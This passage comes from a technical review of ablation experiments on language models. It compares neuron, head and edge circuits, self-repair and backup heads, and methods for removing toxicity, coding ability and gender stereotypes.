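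The ablation test measured how accurately a model did one task while the neurons for a different task were ablated. It used resample ablation, which replaced their values with those from the other prompt in the pair. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points. The last column comes from a separate zero-ablation test on one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains | Same domain, zero ablation |
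|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The difference between the first two columns of results is statistically significant for every domain except social reasoning, and it appears in all six models.

Two controls test whether tasks in the same domain share neurons only because their prompts use similar words. In GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks, the three reasoning domains did not separate. Grouping the tasks by prompt similarity, using several standard measures, also matched the domains much less well than grouping them by neurons. Similar formats could still explain some of the overlap. For example, seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two solved examples.

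These results are good evidence that groups of neurons serve a domain, but not that single tasks have their own modules. Han and colleagues left out the effect of removing a task's own neurons on that task, because they expected it to be obvious. Without that measurement, nobody can calculate a task's specificity gap. For an engineer who wants to remove only one task, the drop on other tasks in the same domain is unwanted damage. Deleting the neurons for subject-verb agreement, for example, would probably harm the rest of the model's grammar but not its arithmetic.

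That could be enough if the unwanted behaviour is a whole domain. But a dangerous ability might sit within a domain that the model needs, and then the ablation's effect on that ability should be compared with its effect on the most similar tasks. Some neurons may serve only one task, since the average overlap of 12.9% means that most of a task's top neurons are absent from a typical neighbour's list. Ablating only those neurons, as Li and Subramani did with components, would show whether doing so removes only that task.

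The choice of ablation also makes the results look stronger. Replacing a neuron's value with its value from the other prompt in a pair pushes the model towards the wrong answer as well as deleting information. With zero ablation, which is closer to permanent deletion, ablating language neurons lowered performance on other language tasks by only 8.5 points, and the equivalent drops within the other three domains were between 1.5 and 6.2 points. Performance on tasks outside the ablated domain fell by less than 1 point.

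Resample ablation can also miss damage to other domains. Suppose a neuron is essential for reading any English sentence but has the same activation on both prompts of a physics pair. Swapping in the value from the other prompt changes nothing, so the neuron looks irrelevant to physics. The zero-ablation results help rule this out, at least for small sets of neurons.

Han and colleagues also give an example of broader damage in free text. They set 5% of the positively scored neurons in Qwen2.5-32B to zero, then asked the model how heat would affect a rubber band. Without the language neurons, the model got the physics right but made grammatical errors, whereas without the physical-reasoning neurons it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions. This is a single example, but it resembles what an engineer would hope to see after removing a domain.

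### Heads with the right attention pattern

One can choose units with less compute by looking for heads that attend to the tokens a task seems to require. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested this on four tasks in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE-1B-7B, the same models as in the closure test on head clusters. The tasks are IOI, greater-than, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and variable binding. In variable binding, the prompt gives the cities where two people live, and the model has to recall one person's city.

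For the greater-than task, for example, Xu picked the five heads that attended most selectively from the last token to the last two digits of the starting year. Xu then replaced the outputs of the selected heads with their average and compared the damage with that from ten random sets of heads in the same layers. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Task and heads ablated | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
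|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, name-mover pattern | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| IOI, S-inhibition pattern | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Greater-than | −69 | −1 | −5 |
| Sequence continuation | −38 | −81 | −2 |
| Variable binding | +37 | −27 | −9 |

Heads with the same attention pattern can be essential in one model and unimportant in another. The greater-than heads are the clearest case, because ablating random sets of heads did almost no damage in any model. The sequence results are weaker evidence than they appear, because all five sequence heads in OLMo are in the first layer, where ablating five random heads lowered performance by 58 points on average.

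In Pythia, removing the five heads picked for variable binding raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of them are mainly attention sinks that also attend to the two cities, and their output seems to interfere with the task. When Xu excluded attention sinks and picked again, ablating the new set reduced accuracy by 16 points. The same filter failed in OLMo, where it also excluded heads needed for the task. Ablating heads one at a time better distinguished helpful heads from harmful ones.

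The grid also contains a small cross-task test. OLMoE has eight heads that attend strongly to the previous token. Ablating them lowered performance by 58 points on sequence continuation, 38 on variable binding and 6 on greater-than, more than ablating the heads picked for each task. But it improved IOI by 26 points. Removing these heads to stop the model from continuing sequences would therefore badly damage variable binding, and testing only IOI would not reveal the harm. In Pythia, ablating the previous-token heads lowered IOI performance by 82 points and did not lower greater-than performance. The tasks that an ablation spares evidently depend on the model as well as on the tasks themselves.

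Ablation can also damage a task without changing its accuracy much. Ablating the S-inhibition heads in OLMoE left IOI accuracy almost unchanged, but the average logit difference between the right and wrong names fell from 3.95 to 0.95. In OLMo, ablating the greater-than heads reduced the margin by about 2 but barely changed accuracy. Li and Subramani, and Han and colleagues, report cross-task damage as lost accuracy, so some tasks that appear unharmed may have become less reliable.

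Xu's figures need some caution because they come from one trained copy of each model, and one baseline conflicts with earlier work. Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on 57% of IOI prompts, while Wang and colleagues found 99.3%. The two studies use similar prompt sentences, so a difference that large suggests that one study's test has a problem, or at least that the result is very sensitive to details. The comparisons between heads within a model may still hold, but a replication by another group would be useful.

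### Why the studies disagree

Li and Subramani's component results appear to show that tasks can't be separated, while Han and colleagues' results appear to show that different parts of the model handle different tasks. Four differences between the experiments together explain most of this disagreement.

| | Component circuits | Neuron circuits | Domain neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Li and Subramani | Li and Subramani | Han and colleagues |
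| Share of units ablated | About 10%, with most MLP blocks (EAP-IG) | Under 0.1% to about 3% | 0.1% of positively scored neurons |
| Main ablation | Zero | Zero | Value from the other prompt |
| Own task tested | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tasks compared | Mostly unrelated, plus one close pair | Mostly unrelated, plus one close pair | Same domain against other domains |

Unit size probably matters most. An MLP block in these models contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks that use different neurons in the same block look identical at the component level. The share of the model removed matters too. When Li and Subramani started from the top 30% of neurons instead of the top 10%, the specificity gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points under EAP-IG. In Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues found that ablating 5% of neurons instead of 0.1% raised the damage to other domains from 2 points to nearly 17. The highest-scoring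 neurons are apparently the most specific, and removing lower-scoring ones takes out more general neurons.

However, removing fewer units helps only if the units themselves are specific enough. Component ablation was still unspecific in most models when the circuits were half the size. Addition's circuit became specific in most models only when it was limited to the top 1% of components.

In both studies of neurons, circuits overlap more when tasks are closely related. Neuron circuits for most pairs of Li and Subramani's tasks barely overlap, but those for ARC Easy and ARC Challenge have an IoU of 0.35 to 0.56. Across 46 tasks, Han and colleagues found more overlap within a domain than between domains, and ablating one task's circuit did much more damage to other tasks in the same domain. Both results are consistent with a model that uses mostly different neurons for arithmetic and grammar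 but many of the same neurons for two kinds of grammar. A specificity gap will therefore look better when measured against distant tasks than against closely related ones, which are often the tasks an engineer most wants to keep.

Findings on how the kind of ablation affects the results are harder to reconcile. Li and Subramani got similar results from mean and zero ablation, and zeroing a task's own neurons often destroyed most of the model's accuracy on that task. In Han and colleagues' test, zeroing neurons did far less than swapping in misleading values. This could be because their model was much larger, because they ablated neurons chosen for a different task, or because later units made up for the loss. Separating these explanations would require zeroing a task's own neurons in a large model, then measuring performance on that task, the tasks most similar to it and a few distant ones.

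## Why a removed circuit may leave the task intact

Deleting the units that normally carry out a task doesn't always stop the model from doing it. Sometimes later units make up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. In other cases, several units were already doing the same job, and the remaining ones are enough. An engineer who wants to remove a behaviour has to find these other units too.

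### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The best-known example is the IOI circuit. When Wang and colleagues ablated its three name movers, the model still did the task, which led them to the backup name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the backups compensate in GPT-2 small. On its prompts, the right name led the wrong one by 2.57 logits. Removing the three name movers lowered the lead only to 2.29, so the odds fell from about 13 to 1 to about 10 to 1. The eight backups' direct contribution to the lead roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

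Gong and colleagues then removed the name movers again, but held the backups at their normal outputs so that the backups could not respond. This lowered the lead by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups account for part of the repair. But a lead of about 1.7 remained, or odds of more than 5 to 1, so the eight documented backups can't be the whole explanation.

Self-repair also occurs outside this circuit. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when one layer of a language model is ablated, later layers can compensate. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, McGrath's team named this the Hydra effect after the monster that grew new heads for each one cut off.

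Some of the compensation is a side effect of normalisation. Each component rescales the residual stream to a standard size before reading it, so if removing a head shrinks the stream, the remaining contributions become larger. To measure this effect, Gong and colleagues kept the scaling factors from the intact run. The backups' importance still grew about 80% as much, so rescaling explains only a small part of their response.

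### Two units, either of which is enough

Suppose a model does a task if at least one of two units, A and B, sends a signal of 1. In a parallel pair, both units always send it. In a pair with a dormant backup, A sends the signal and B stays at 0 unless A's signal is missing. The table shows the share of the task lost under each intervention.

| Intervention | Parallel pair | Dormant backup |
|---|---|---|
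| Remove A | 0 | 0 |
| Remove B | 0 | 0 |
| Remove both | 1 | 1 |
| Remove A and hold B at its normal output | 0 | 1 |

In the OR gates that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, each unit scores zero when ablated alone. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that a dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model as a unit that does nothing, so no score based on these quantities can distinguish the two.

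The two designs differ in the last row, where A is removed and B is held at its normal output. This keeps a dormant backup inactive and shows that A was performing the task. In a parallel pair, B's normal output is already enough, so the redundancy shows only when both units are removed. The neurons that redundantly promote "an" are closer to the parallel pair. The backup name movers fall between the two designs, since they already contribute to the right answer before anything is removed.

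### Pinning heads and scoring sets

Vaidyanathan and colleagues use both remedies. They "pin" some of the units downstream of an ablated set at their values on the clean prompt, and they score sets of units instead of single ones. On IOI, pinning reverses the ranking of the two groups of heads:

| | Name movers | Backup name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Scored alone | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Scored with pinning | 1.16 | 0.60 |

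Without pinning, an engineer would conclude that the backups matter about five times as much as the name movers they back up, because the backups can compensate for the name movers and apparently have little backup of their own.

Scoring every possible set would take too long, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues trained a search method, JuntaLearner, to find sets worth scoring. It repeatedly draws sets of attention heads, patches each set with values from corrupted prompts, and measures how much the right answer's lead falls. Heads in the more damaging sets become more likely to be drawn again. The sets shrink during training, from 20 heads to 1 in GPT-2 small and from 142 to 7 in Llama-3.1-8B. The large sets reveal effects that appear only when several heads are patched together, and the smaller ones help distinguish the effects of individual heads.

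The method was tested on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with five tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, repeating a sequence, and tracking which object is in which box. The scores below average the removal effect and specificity over circuits of 1 to about 25 heads, weighted toward smaller circuits. "Worst" is the lowest score among the 15 combinations of model and task. Signed rankings put the most helpful heads first, while unsigned rankings order heads by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign. MAttr is a recent method that trains for faithfulness.

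| Method | Removal, mean | Removal, worst | Specificity, mean | Specificity, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Single-head patching, signed | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Single-head patching, unsigned | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
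| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

The second row, which uses one setting per model, tests JuntaLearner more fairly, because the researchers chose the tuned settings for their high scores on these same measures. In that row, JuntaLearner beats signed single-head patching by only 0.01 on both averages. Switching single-head patching from unsigned to signed scores brings a much larger gain. Unsigned rankings probably include heads that make the right answer less likely, such as the negative name movers, and removing those improves performance on the task.

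The results also vary by model. In GPT-2 small, JuntaLearner, signed single-head patching and signed EAP are within a few hundredths of each other on nearly every task. In Llama-3.1-8B, JuntaLearner does better than every attribution method on both measures when the five tasks are pooled. On the slowest task, it takes about 15 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for patching each head. In Qwen3-1.7B, signed EAP-IG removes four of the five tasks as well as the strongest methods, but its specificity is negative on three, meaning ablation harms the other tasks more than the target. Its top-ranked heads tend to be the same for every task.

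Pinning mattered less for removal than the IOI example suggests. The standard settings for all three models pin nothing. Pinning every eligible head lowered both scores in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, while in Qwen3-1.7B it improved specificity slightly but made removal worse. This makes sense because the final test lets the rest of the model respond freely, as it would after a real deletion. Pinning shows which heads the model normally uses for the task, but an engineer removing the task needs to know which heads the model can't do it without. Starting with large sets of heads, by contrast, improved both scores in every model compared with training on single heads throughout.

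All the circuits in this comparison consist of attention heads. In GPT-2 small, patching only the first MLP block makes the model fail every task, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues also excluded MLP blocks from the removal tests on a second benchmark.

### Finding the backups of a known circuit

If the main heads are already known, there is a more direct way to look for their backups. Gong and colleagues' method, CoAx, ablates each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads:

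CoAx score = effect after removing the main heads − effect in the intact model

The effect measures how much the model's predictions change across its whole vocabulary, so the method doesn't require the right answers. A head that is equally important in both conditions scores zero.

When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers, CoAx ranked a randomly chosen documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best score computed only on the intact model did so 67% of the time. They also removed other sets of three heads, matched for depth and for the damage caused by removing them. CoAx then ranked the backups no better than chance, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads rather than to damage in general. A simpler measure, the change in how strongly each head's output favours the right name, reached 97%, but it requires knowing the right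 answers. The comparison is also biased towards this measure, because researchers first identified the backups in much the same way.

The eight heads that CoAx ranked highest differ slightly from the eight documented backups and may be a better list. Holding CoAx's eight at their normal outputs after removing the name movers lowered the right name's lead by 0.90 logits, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and an average of 0.27 for eight random heads. Gong and colleagues say that deleting their eight heads closely matches deleting the documented ones. The two deletions left the model with similar predictions, but the right name's lead differed by 0.99 logits. Deleting eight random heads instead gave a difference of 1.24, so the match is poor on this measure.

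Evidence from other circuits is weaker. Across twelve tests on four kinds of head, CoAx scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with how much repair each head performed. In eight other models, CoAx did better than random selection at completing circuits for repeating text. The method also depends on starting with the right main heads, which single-unit scores may miss. Still, it suggests that a sensible way to remove a circuit is to ablate it, score the remaining heads again, and add to the circuit those whose importance has grown.

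### Removing one of two readings

Ablation can have little effect even if no unit ever responds to the loss of another. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, analyses this case for models that must choose between two ways of reading an input. Suppose a prompt shows a word either plainly or in code, and a marker indicates which. The model adds up a score, then reads the word as plain if the score is positive and decodes it if the score is negative. Two units, which Khemais calls carriers, pass on what the marker indicates. These invented numbers show what happens when they are deleted:

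| | Plain prompt | Coded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the model | +1 | +1 |
| Carrier 1 | +2 | −2 |
| Carrier 2 | +2 | −2 |
| Total | +5 | −3 |
| Total without carrier 1 | +3 | −1 |
| Total without both carriers | +1 | +1 |

Removing one carrier changes no answers. Removing both carriers gives plain and coded prompts the same score, so the model treats every prompt as plain. It still answers plain prompts correctly but makes a predictable mistake on coded ones.

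Khemais calls this conditional collapse and proves that it happens exactly when the removed contributions average zero over the two prompts and nothing left in the model distinguishes the prompts. Both prompts then receive the average of their original scores, here (5 − 3)/2 = 1, and the sign of that average determines which reading remains.

Patching and ablation can disagree about a single unit. In the same example, replacing carrier 1's value on the coded prompt with its value on the plain prompt changes the total from −3 to +1, which flips the decision. Setting it to zero only raises the total to −1, so the decision stays the same. Patching changes the total by the difference between the carrier's values on the two prompts, while ablation subtracts its value on the current prompt, so the size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other. A unit with the same large value on both prompts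 would look irrelevant under patching, but deleting it could change the answer.

This may partly explain why Han and colleagues found that zeroing neurons did much less damage than swapping in values from the paired prompt. In the example, which involves no self-repair, swapping moves the score twice as far as zeroing.

The theory rests on four assumptions:

- Each carrier adds to the residual stream along a fixed direction.
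- The carriers use only a few directions (none of the proofs depends on this).
- Deleting some carriers leaves everything else unchanged.
- The decision depends on the sign of a linear function of the final stream.

The third assumption does not hold in real transformers. An MLP block reads the output of the heads in its own layer, so removing a head also changes the block's output. For a layer that feeds directly into the model's output, Khemais derives the exact size of this error, which is zero if only the MLP block is ablated.

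Khemais tested the predictions on five four-layer transformers trained on a task much like the example. Each prompt lists three keys with their values, then gives a marker and either a key or its code, and the network must return the key's value. The ablations deleted a few directions from the weights of the carriers. In two networks, at least one ablation made the model decode plain keys on 86% or 87% of the test prompts. In two others, no tested ablation caused either kind of misreading on more than half of the test prompts.

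A larger deletion can restore a behaviour that a smaller one removed, as happened in the fifth network. Ablating one head made the network decode 93% of plain keys by mistake, while it still got 96% of the coded prompts right. Ablating the same head together with the MLP block in its layer reversed the error: the network read 98% of codes as plain keys, and its accuracy on plain keys returned to 99.7%. This reversal is impossible under the theory's exact conditions, so at least one of the two ablations must violate them.

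Patching and ablation also gave different results, as predicted. In another network trained on the task, patching the first MLP block flipped 85% of answers, but ablating the weights at the same site left 57% of answers correct.

The theory is less useful for predicting what a particular deletion will do. A version of its conditions that allows small deviations guaranteed a collapse in only 10% of the cases tested, but 44.5% collapsed. The theory's predictions got worse as the measured interaction between units grew, with a rank correlation of −0.83 over 39 ablations. Khemais first saw a clear cut-off between success and failure in 14 of these ablations, but withdrew the claim when it failed on all 39. The correlation also appeared in a smaller network trained on a different task, after Khemais relaxed the rule for what counts as a carrier.

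Deletions across several layers are harder still. The companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), measured them in the same five networks. The median interaction between layers was 0.59 logits, about twice the median within layers, and the two kinds of interaction often partly cancelled. The paper also tests the theory on a pretrained language model, with results that Khemais describes as mixed.

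### How the IOI score depends on the test

Researchers can also reach different conclusions about the same circuit because they ablate it differently. Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation test, and they varied three of them for the IOI circuit. In the original study, that circuit had kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

| Choice | Options | Effect on the IOI score |
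|---|---|---|
| Size of the units | Heads, MLP blocks, neurons, features | Not varied |
| Part of the graph | Nodes, edges or whole paths | Higher with edges than with nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, corrupted prompt or noise | Lower with corrupted prompts than with means |
| Token positions | All, or only those named in the circuit | Lower with all positions |
| Direction | Damage a clean run or restore a corrupted one | Not varied |
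| Set | The circuit or everything outside it | Not varied |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The version closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed, with edges at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%. The isolated circuit therefore favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did, which suggests the circuit leaves out parts that work against the right answer.

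Apparently minor details also affected the score. It rose with the number of prompts used to compute the means, and it depended on which name came first in the sentence. Wang and colleagues divided one average by the other. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores, partly because a few prompts reached tens of thousands of per cent. This can happen when the full model barely prefers either name, which makes the denominator close to zero. Scores varied widely even among ordinary prompts, so a circuit that looks faithful on average may poorly describe what the model does on many of them.

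### Optimal ablation

One reason for this sensitivity is that replacing an activation deletes information and may also insert misleading information. Li and Janson (2024) call this insertion spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. A head that receives a value from another prompt may pass on the wrong name, and later units may never have received a value of zero in training. Either replacement can harm the output even if the deleted information was unimportant.

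Their reply is to replace the activation with whichever constant does the least damage:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average loss on the task when the unit always outputs a

The constant is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about any particular one. Li and Janson find it by gradient descent, starting from the unit's mean. By definition, no other replacement that ignores the prompt does less damage on average, so any extra damage from zero, mean or random resample ablation must come from spoofing.

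On IOI, that extra damage made up most of the total. For the median component in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did only 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation, and 18% as much as swapping in values from random IOI prompts. But it did 89% as much damage as swapping in values from the same sentence with different names, a swap that gives later units less contradictory information.

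Optimal ablation also makes hand-traced circuits look better. When Li and Janson used it on everything outside the circuit, the best IOI circuit their search found had a loss only 29% below that of a hand-traced circuit of the same size. With the other kinds of ablation, even circuits smaller than the hand-traced one had losses about 85% below its loss. Spoofing may have been hiding the merits of the hand-traced circuit. However, the constants are trained on the task, so they can also supply any information that is the same on every prompt, such as that the answer is a name.

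### Choices that matter for removal

Deleting a circuit affects every token position in a normal run of the model, and the rest of the model can change its activations in response. A test of the deletion should therefore ablate the circuit itself at all positions, without holding any other activations fixed.

The replacement value should be one that the edited model could use, which rules out values from a corrupted prompt. Such values can exaggerate the effect on the target task and hide collateral damage, as with the prompt pairs that Han and colleagues used. Miller and colleagues give an example of hidden damage from a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about position, so swapping in the value from another prompt changes nothing, but zeroing the edge destroys information that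 the program needs.

Zero is the natural value to test, since deleting a head's output weights sets its output to zero. An engineer can also replace the output with a fixed constant by deleting the weights and adding the constant back as a bias. It would make sense to choose the constant that does the least damage to the tasks the model should keep. Optimal ablation fitted to the target task is more useful as a stress test, because if the model fails at the task even with the most favourable constants, spoofing can't be the reason.

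Because of redundancy, engineers also need to test candidates for deletion together and rescore the remaining units after each deletion. The effects of ablation also vary widely between prompts. An ablation that halves the right answer's average lead might stop the behaviour on some prompts and leave it untouched on others, so engineers should check the prompts where the behaviour survives best as well as the average.

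## Experiments that remove unwanted behaviour

Most of the ablation experiments so far used harmless tasks such as IOI, because the researchers wanted to understand how models work. Researchers have less often tried to remove something from a model, such as toxic language, programming ability or gender stereotypes. Those who have tried chose what to ablate in different ways. They also used different criteria for removal, so the same edit could count as a success in one study and a failure in another.

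### Twelve edges and toxic text

Li, Davies and Nadeau set out the problem formally in 2023. They define a behaviour as a kind of text (strictly, a probability distribution over texts) that the model predicts well, meaning that its loss on this text is below some threshold K. Removing the behaviour means producing an edited model that meets two conditions:

- Efficacy: its loss on the target text is above K.
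- Specificity: its loss is no higher than the original model's on every behaviour that has no text in common with the target.

The specificity condition is too strict to check because it covers every unrelated behaviour. It also doesn't protect anything that overlaps with the target, even slightly. If the target is toxic posts, for example, the condition doesn't protect a collection of mostly civil political arguments that includes one toxic post.

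To find the edges to cut, they trained a mask, much like the learned masks that researchers use to find circuits, but with the opposite goal. Training minimises

loss on ordinary text − α × loss on toxic text + λ × number of cut edges

where α sets how much weight the toxic text gets. The mask starts with every edge intact, and λ grows during training. This encourages the mask to find cuts that work first and then to give up the ones it can do without. Li, Davies and Nadeau argue that a mask is safer than fine-tuning when there are few examples of the bad behaviour. Fine-tuning can adjust every weight in the model, so it could simply memorise the examples, while a mask can only switch existing connections off.

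They tested this on GPT-2 small. The ordinary text was 10,000 samples of web pages, and the toxic text came from posts on a 4chan politics board that an automatic classifier had scored above 0.9 out of 1 for toxicity. One mask cut 12 of the 11,611 edges using zero ablation, and another cut 84 using mean ablation.

| Model | Loss on toxic text | Toxicity of completions, worst prompts | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text that follows toxic text |
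|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.954 | 0.944 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 edges cut | 5.027 | 0.567 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 edges cut | 4.895 | 0.441 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Task arithmetic | 5.357 | 0.631 | 4.427 | 4.731 |
| Fine-tuning | 11.817 | 0.008 | 4.240 | 7.402 |

The worst prompts are those for which the original model's completions scored above 0.9. Fine-tuning used the same objective without the edge penalty. Task arithmetic fine-tunes a copy of the model on toxic text, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights.

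Fine-tuning almost eliminated toxic completions and did not harm performance on ordinary text by itself. But when ordinary text followed toxic text, the loss rose by 2.8, which makes the correct token about 16 times less likely on average. The fine-tuned model seems to lose coherence after any toxic text, and a test on ordinary text alone would have missed this. Cutting edges caused almost no damage on either test.

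However, the ablated models don't meet the paper's own criterion for removal, which requires the edit to raise the loss on toxic text from below a threshold K to above it. Li, Davies and Nadeau never set K, but cutting 84 edges slightly lowered the loss, so no value of K would work. With 12 edges cut, K would have to lie between 4.954 and 5.027. They claim that the model with 12 edges cut beats task arithmetic on every measure, but task arithmetic raised the loss on toxic text more.

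The two measures of removal may disagree because the loss is averaged over all the words in a post, most of which are ordinary. A model could become much less likely to write a slur without its loss changing much. If so, the toxicity of the completions is the better measure. Even by this measure, ablation only weakened the behaviour. The average score on the worst prompts was 0.567, so many completions were probably still toxic.

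The same method met the criterion much more convincingly in a tiny image classifier, which is not a transformer. This network has one hidden layer of 50 neurons and sorts handwritten digits into five classes of two digits each, so guessing would score 20%. Because 3 shares its output with another digit, the method could not succeed just by disconnecting that output. Using 30 examples of the digit 3, the researchers found 400 of the network's roughly 38,000 connections to cut. Accuracy on new 3s fell from nearly perfect to 21%, while accuracy on the other digits fell only from 99% to 97%.

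### Ranking neurons by a ratio

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, deleted neurons instead of edges, and did so without any training. Their method, selective pruning, needs two datasets: a forget set, on which performance should fall, and a retain set, on which it should stay the same. It gives each neuron the score

score = importance on the forget set / (importance on the retain set + ε)

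Importance is usually the neuron's average absolute activation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron with an importance of 0.8 on the forget set and 0.1 on the retain set scores about 8, while a neuron with 0.8 on both scores about 1. The method deletes the first neuron much sooner, even though both are equally active on the forget set.

The ratio is quick to compute but has two weaknesses. It doesn't account for the overall level of activity, so a neuron with importances of 0.008 and 0.001 also scores about 8 if ε is small enough, although deleting it would probably change very little. The ratio also measures a neuron's activity rather than its effect on the output, and earlier experiments showed that these can be quite different.

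Pochinkov and Schoots deleted 2% of a model's MLP neurons at a time by setting their weights to zero. They recalculated the neurons' scores after each step, partly because other neurons may take over from deleted ones. Recalculating made little difference at first. After heavier pruning, however, ranking the neurons only once gave odd results, with performance on code sometimes improving as more neurons were deleted.

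The main experiments were designed to remove programming ability while preserving general text prediction. In OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta, ablation reduced accuracy at predicting the next token by 80% on code and 20% on general text. Stopping the ablation earlier reduced accuracy by 35% on code and 5% on general text. Next-token accuracy doesn't directly measure whether the model could still write a working program.

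In image models, recognising birds was easy to separate from recognising other things. Python was harder to separate from code in general than code was from ordinary text, partly because the retain set of general code includes Python. Even a perfect removal of Python would therefore lower the score on that set.

The choice of unit mattered about as much as it did in Li and Subramani's cross-task ablations. The table shows the largest gap Pochinkov and Schoots found between the accuracy lost on code and on general text, in percentage points. They counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the model's top ten, and ignored the 50 most common tokens. An attention neuron is a single entry in the vector that a head produces before its output matrix.

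| Units deleted | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 65.6 | 65.6 | 38.7 |
| Attention neurons | 37.6 | 35.0 | 37.4 |
| Whole attention heads | 15.1 | 15.1 | 18.9 |

Deleting whole heads was the least selective choice in every model. Deleting MLP neurons was much more selective than deleting attention neurons in OPT and Galactica, but barely more selective in Pythia. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that the MLP neurons in OPT and Galactica became more specialised because those models were trained with dropout, which randomly switches units off during training. Pythia's developers didn't use it. This explanation is plausible, but the three models also differ in other ways, including their training data.

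### A model that is too broken to be toxic

Pochinkov and Schoots also used selective pruning to reduce toxicity. They deleted 6.5% of the attention neurons in GPT-2 Large, then generated 1,000 completions of the prompt "I don't care if this is controversial". The share of toxic completions fell from 3.5% to 0.3%, or from about 35 completions to about 3. Perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) rose from 18.0 to 18.5 on Wikipedia text. This is a good result for a method that needs no training, and task arithmetic had achieved a similar reduction for the same rise in perplexity. But the result is based on a small number of toxic completions, all from one prompt.

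In Llama-2-7B, deleting 0.5% of the MLP neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons in a single step reduced toxic completions from 1.5% to zero. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. Guessing would score 25%, so the score had little room to fall. The small rise in perplexity, from 7.90 to 7.94, is better evidence that the deletion did little damage.

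After a second step of the same size, the model's MMLU score dropped to 0%, its perplexity rose above 100,000, and its output became garbled. The share of completions above the toxicity threshold stayed at zero, so a researcher who checked only that number could not have told the broken model from a successfully edited one. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that the second step removed a few critical MLP neurons with very large activations. Because each neuron's score is a ratio, a neuron that every task needs can still rank high enough to be deleted if it is somewhat more active on the forget set.

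Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, found a similar collapse when they used selective pruning as a baseline. Pruning could remove the models' ability to solve school maths problems while keeping their ability to write Python. When they tried the reverse, the models produced nonsense even after losing just 0.01% of the neurons. They think the two skills share neurons, but sharing alone doesn't explain why the method failed in only one direction. The loss of a few critical neurons seems at least as likely an explanation.

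### Stereotypes and facts about gender

Gender bias is a harder target than code because the unwanted behaviour and the wanted one can produce the same word. For example, an engineer would want to remove the stereotype that leads a model to continue "The nurse is nice, isn't" with "she", but keep the model's ability to continue "The woman is nice, isn't" with "she", which relies on the meaning of "woman".

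In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) built a set of factual and stereotype prompts about gender and tested whether the two can be separated in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. They traced circuits with EAP-IG, keeping the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of performance on each type of prompt. In Llama, the circuit for inferring gender from a stereotype fully preserved performance when the prompt contained a pronoun instead (faithfulness 1.0). Circuits from factual prompts also preserved most of the performance on stereotype prompts.

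Veloso and Schütze then ranked the MLP neurons by their contribution to stereotyped answers and ablated the top 10 or 50 by setting them to zero. The table shows the percentage of its probability that Llama gave to each of three possible answers: the expected gender, the opposite gender, and a neutral word such as "they" or "person".

| Neurons ablated | Stereotype prompts: expected | Opposite | Neutral | Factual prompts: expected | Opposite | Neutral |
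|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 28.9 | 3.4 | 91.5 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 63.6 | 26.4 | 10.0 | 90.1 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 47.0 | 23.8 | 29.2 | 79.9 | 12.4 | 7.8 |

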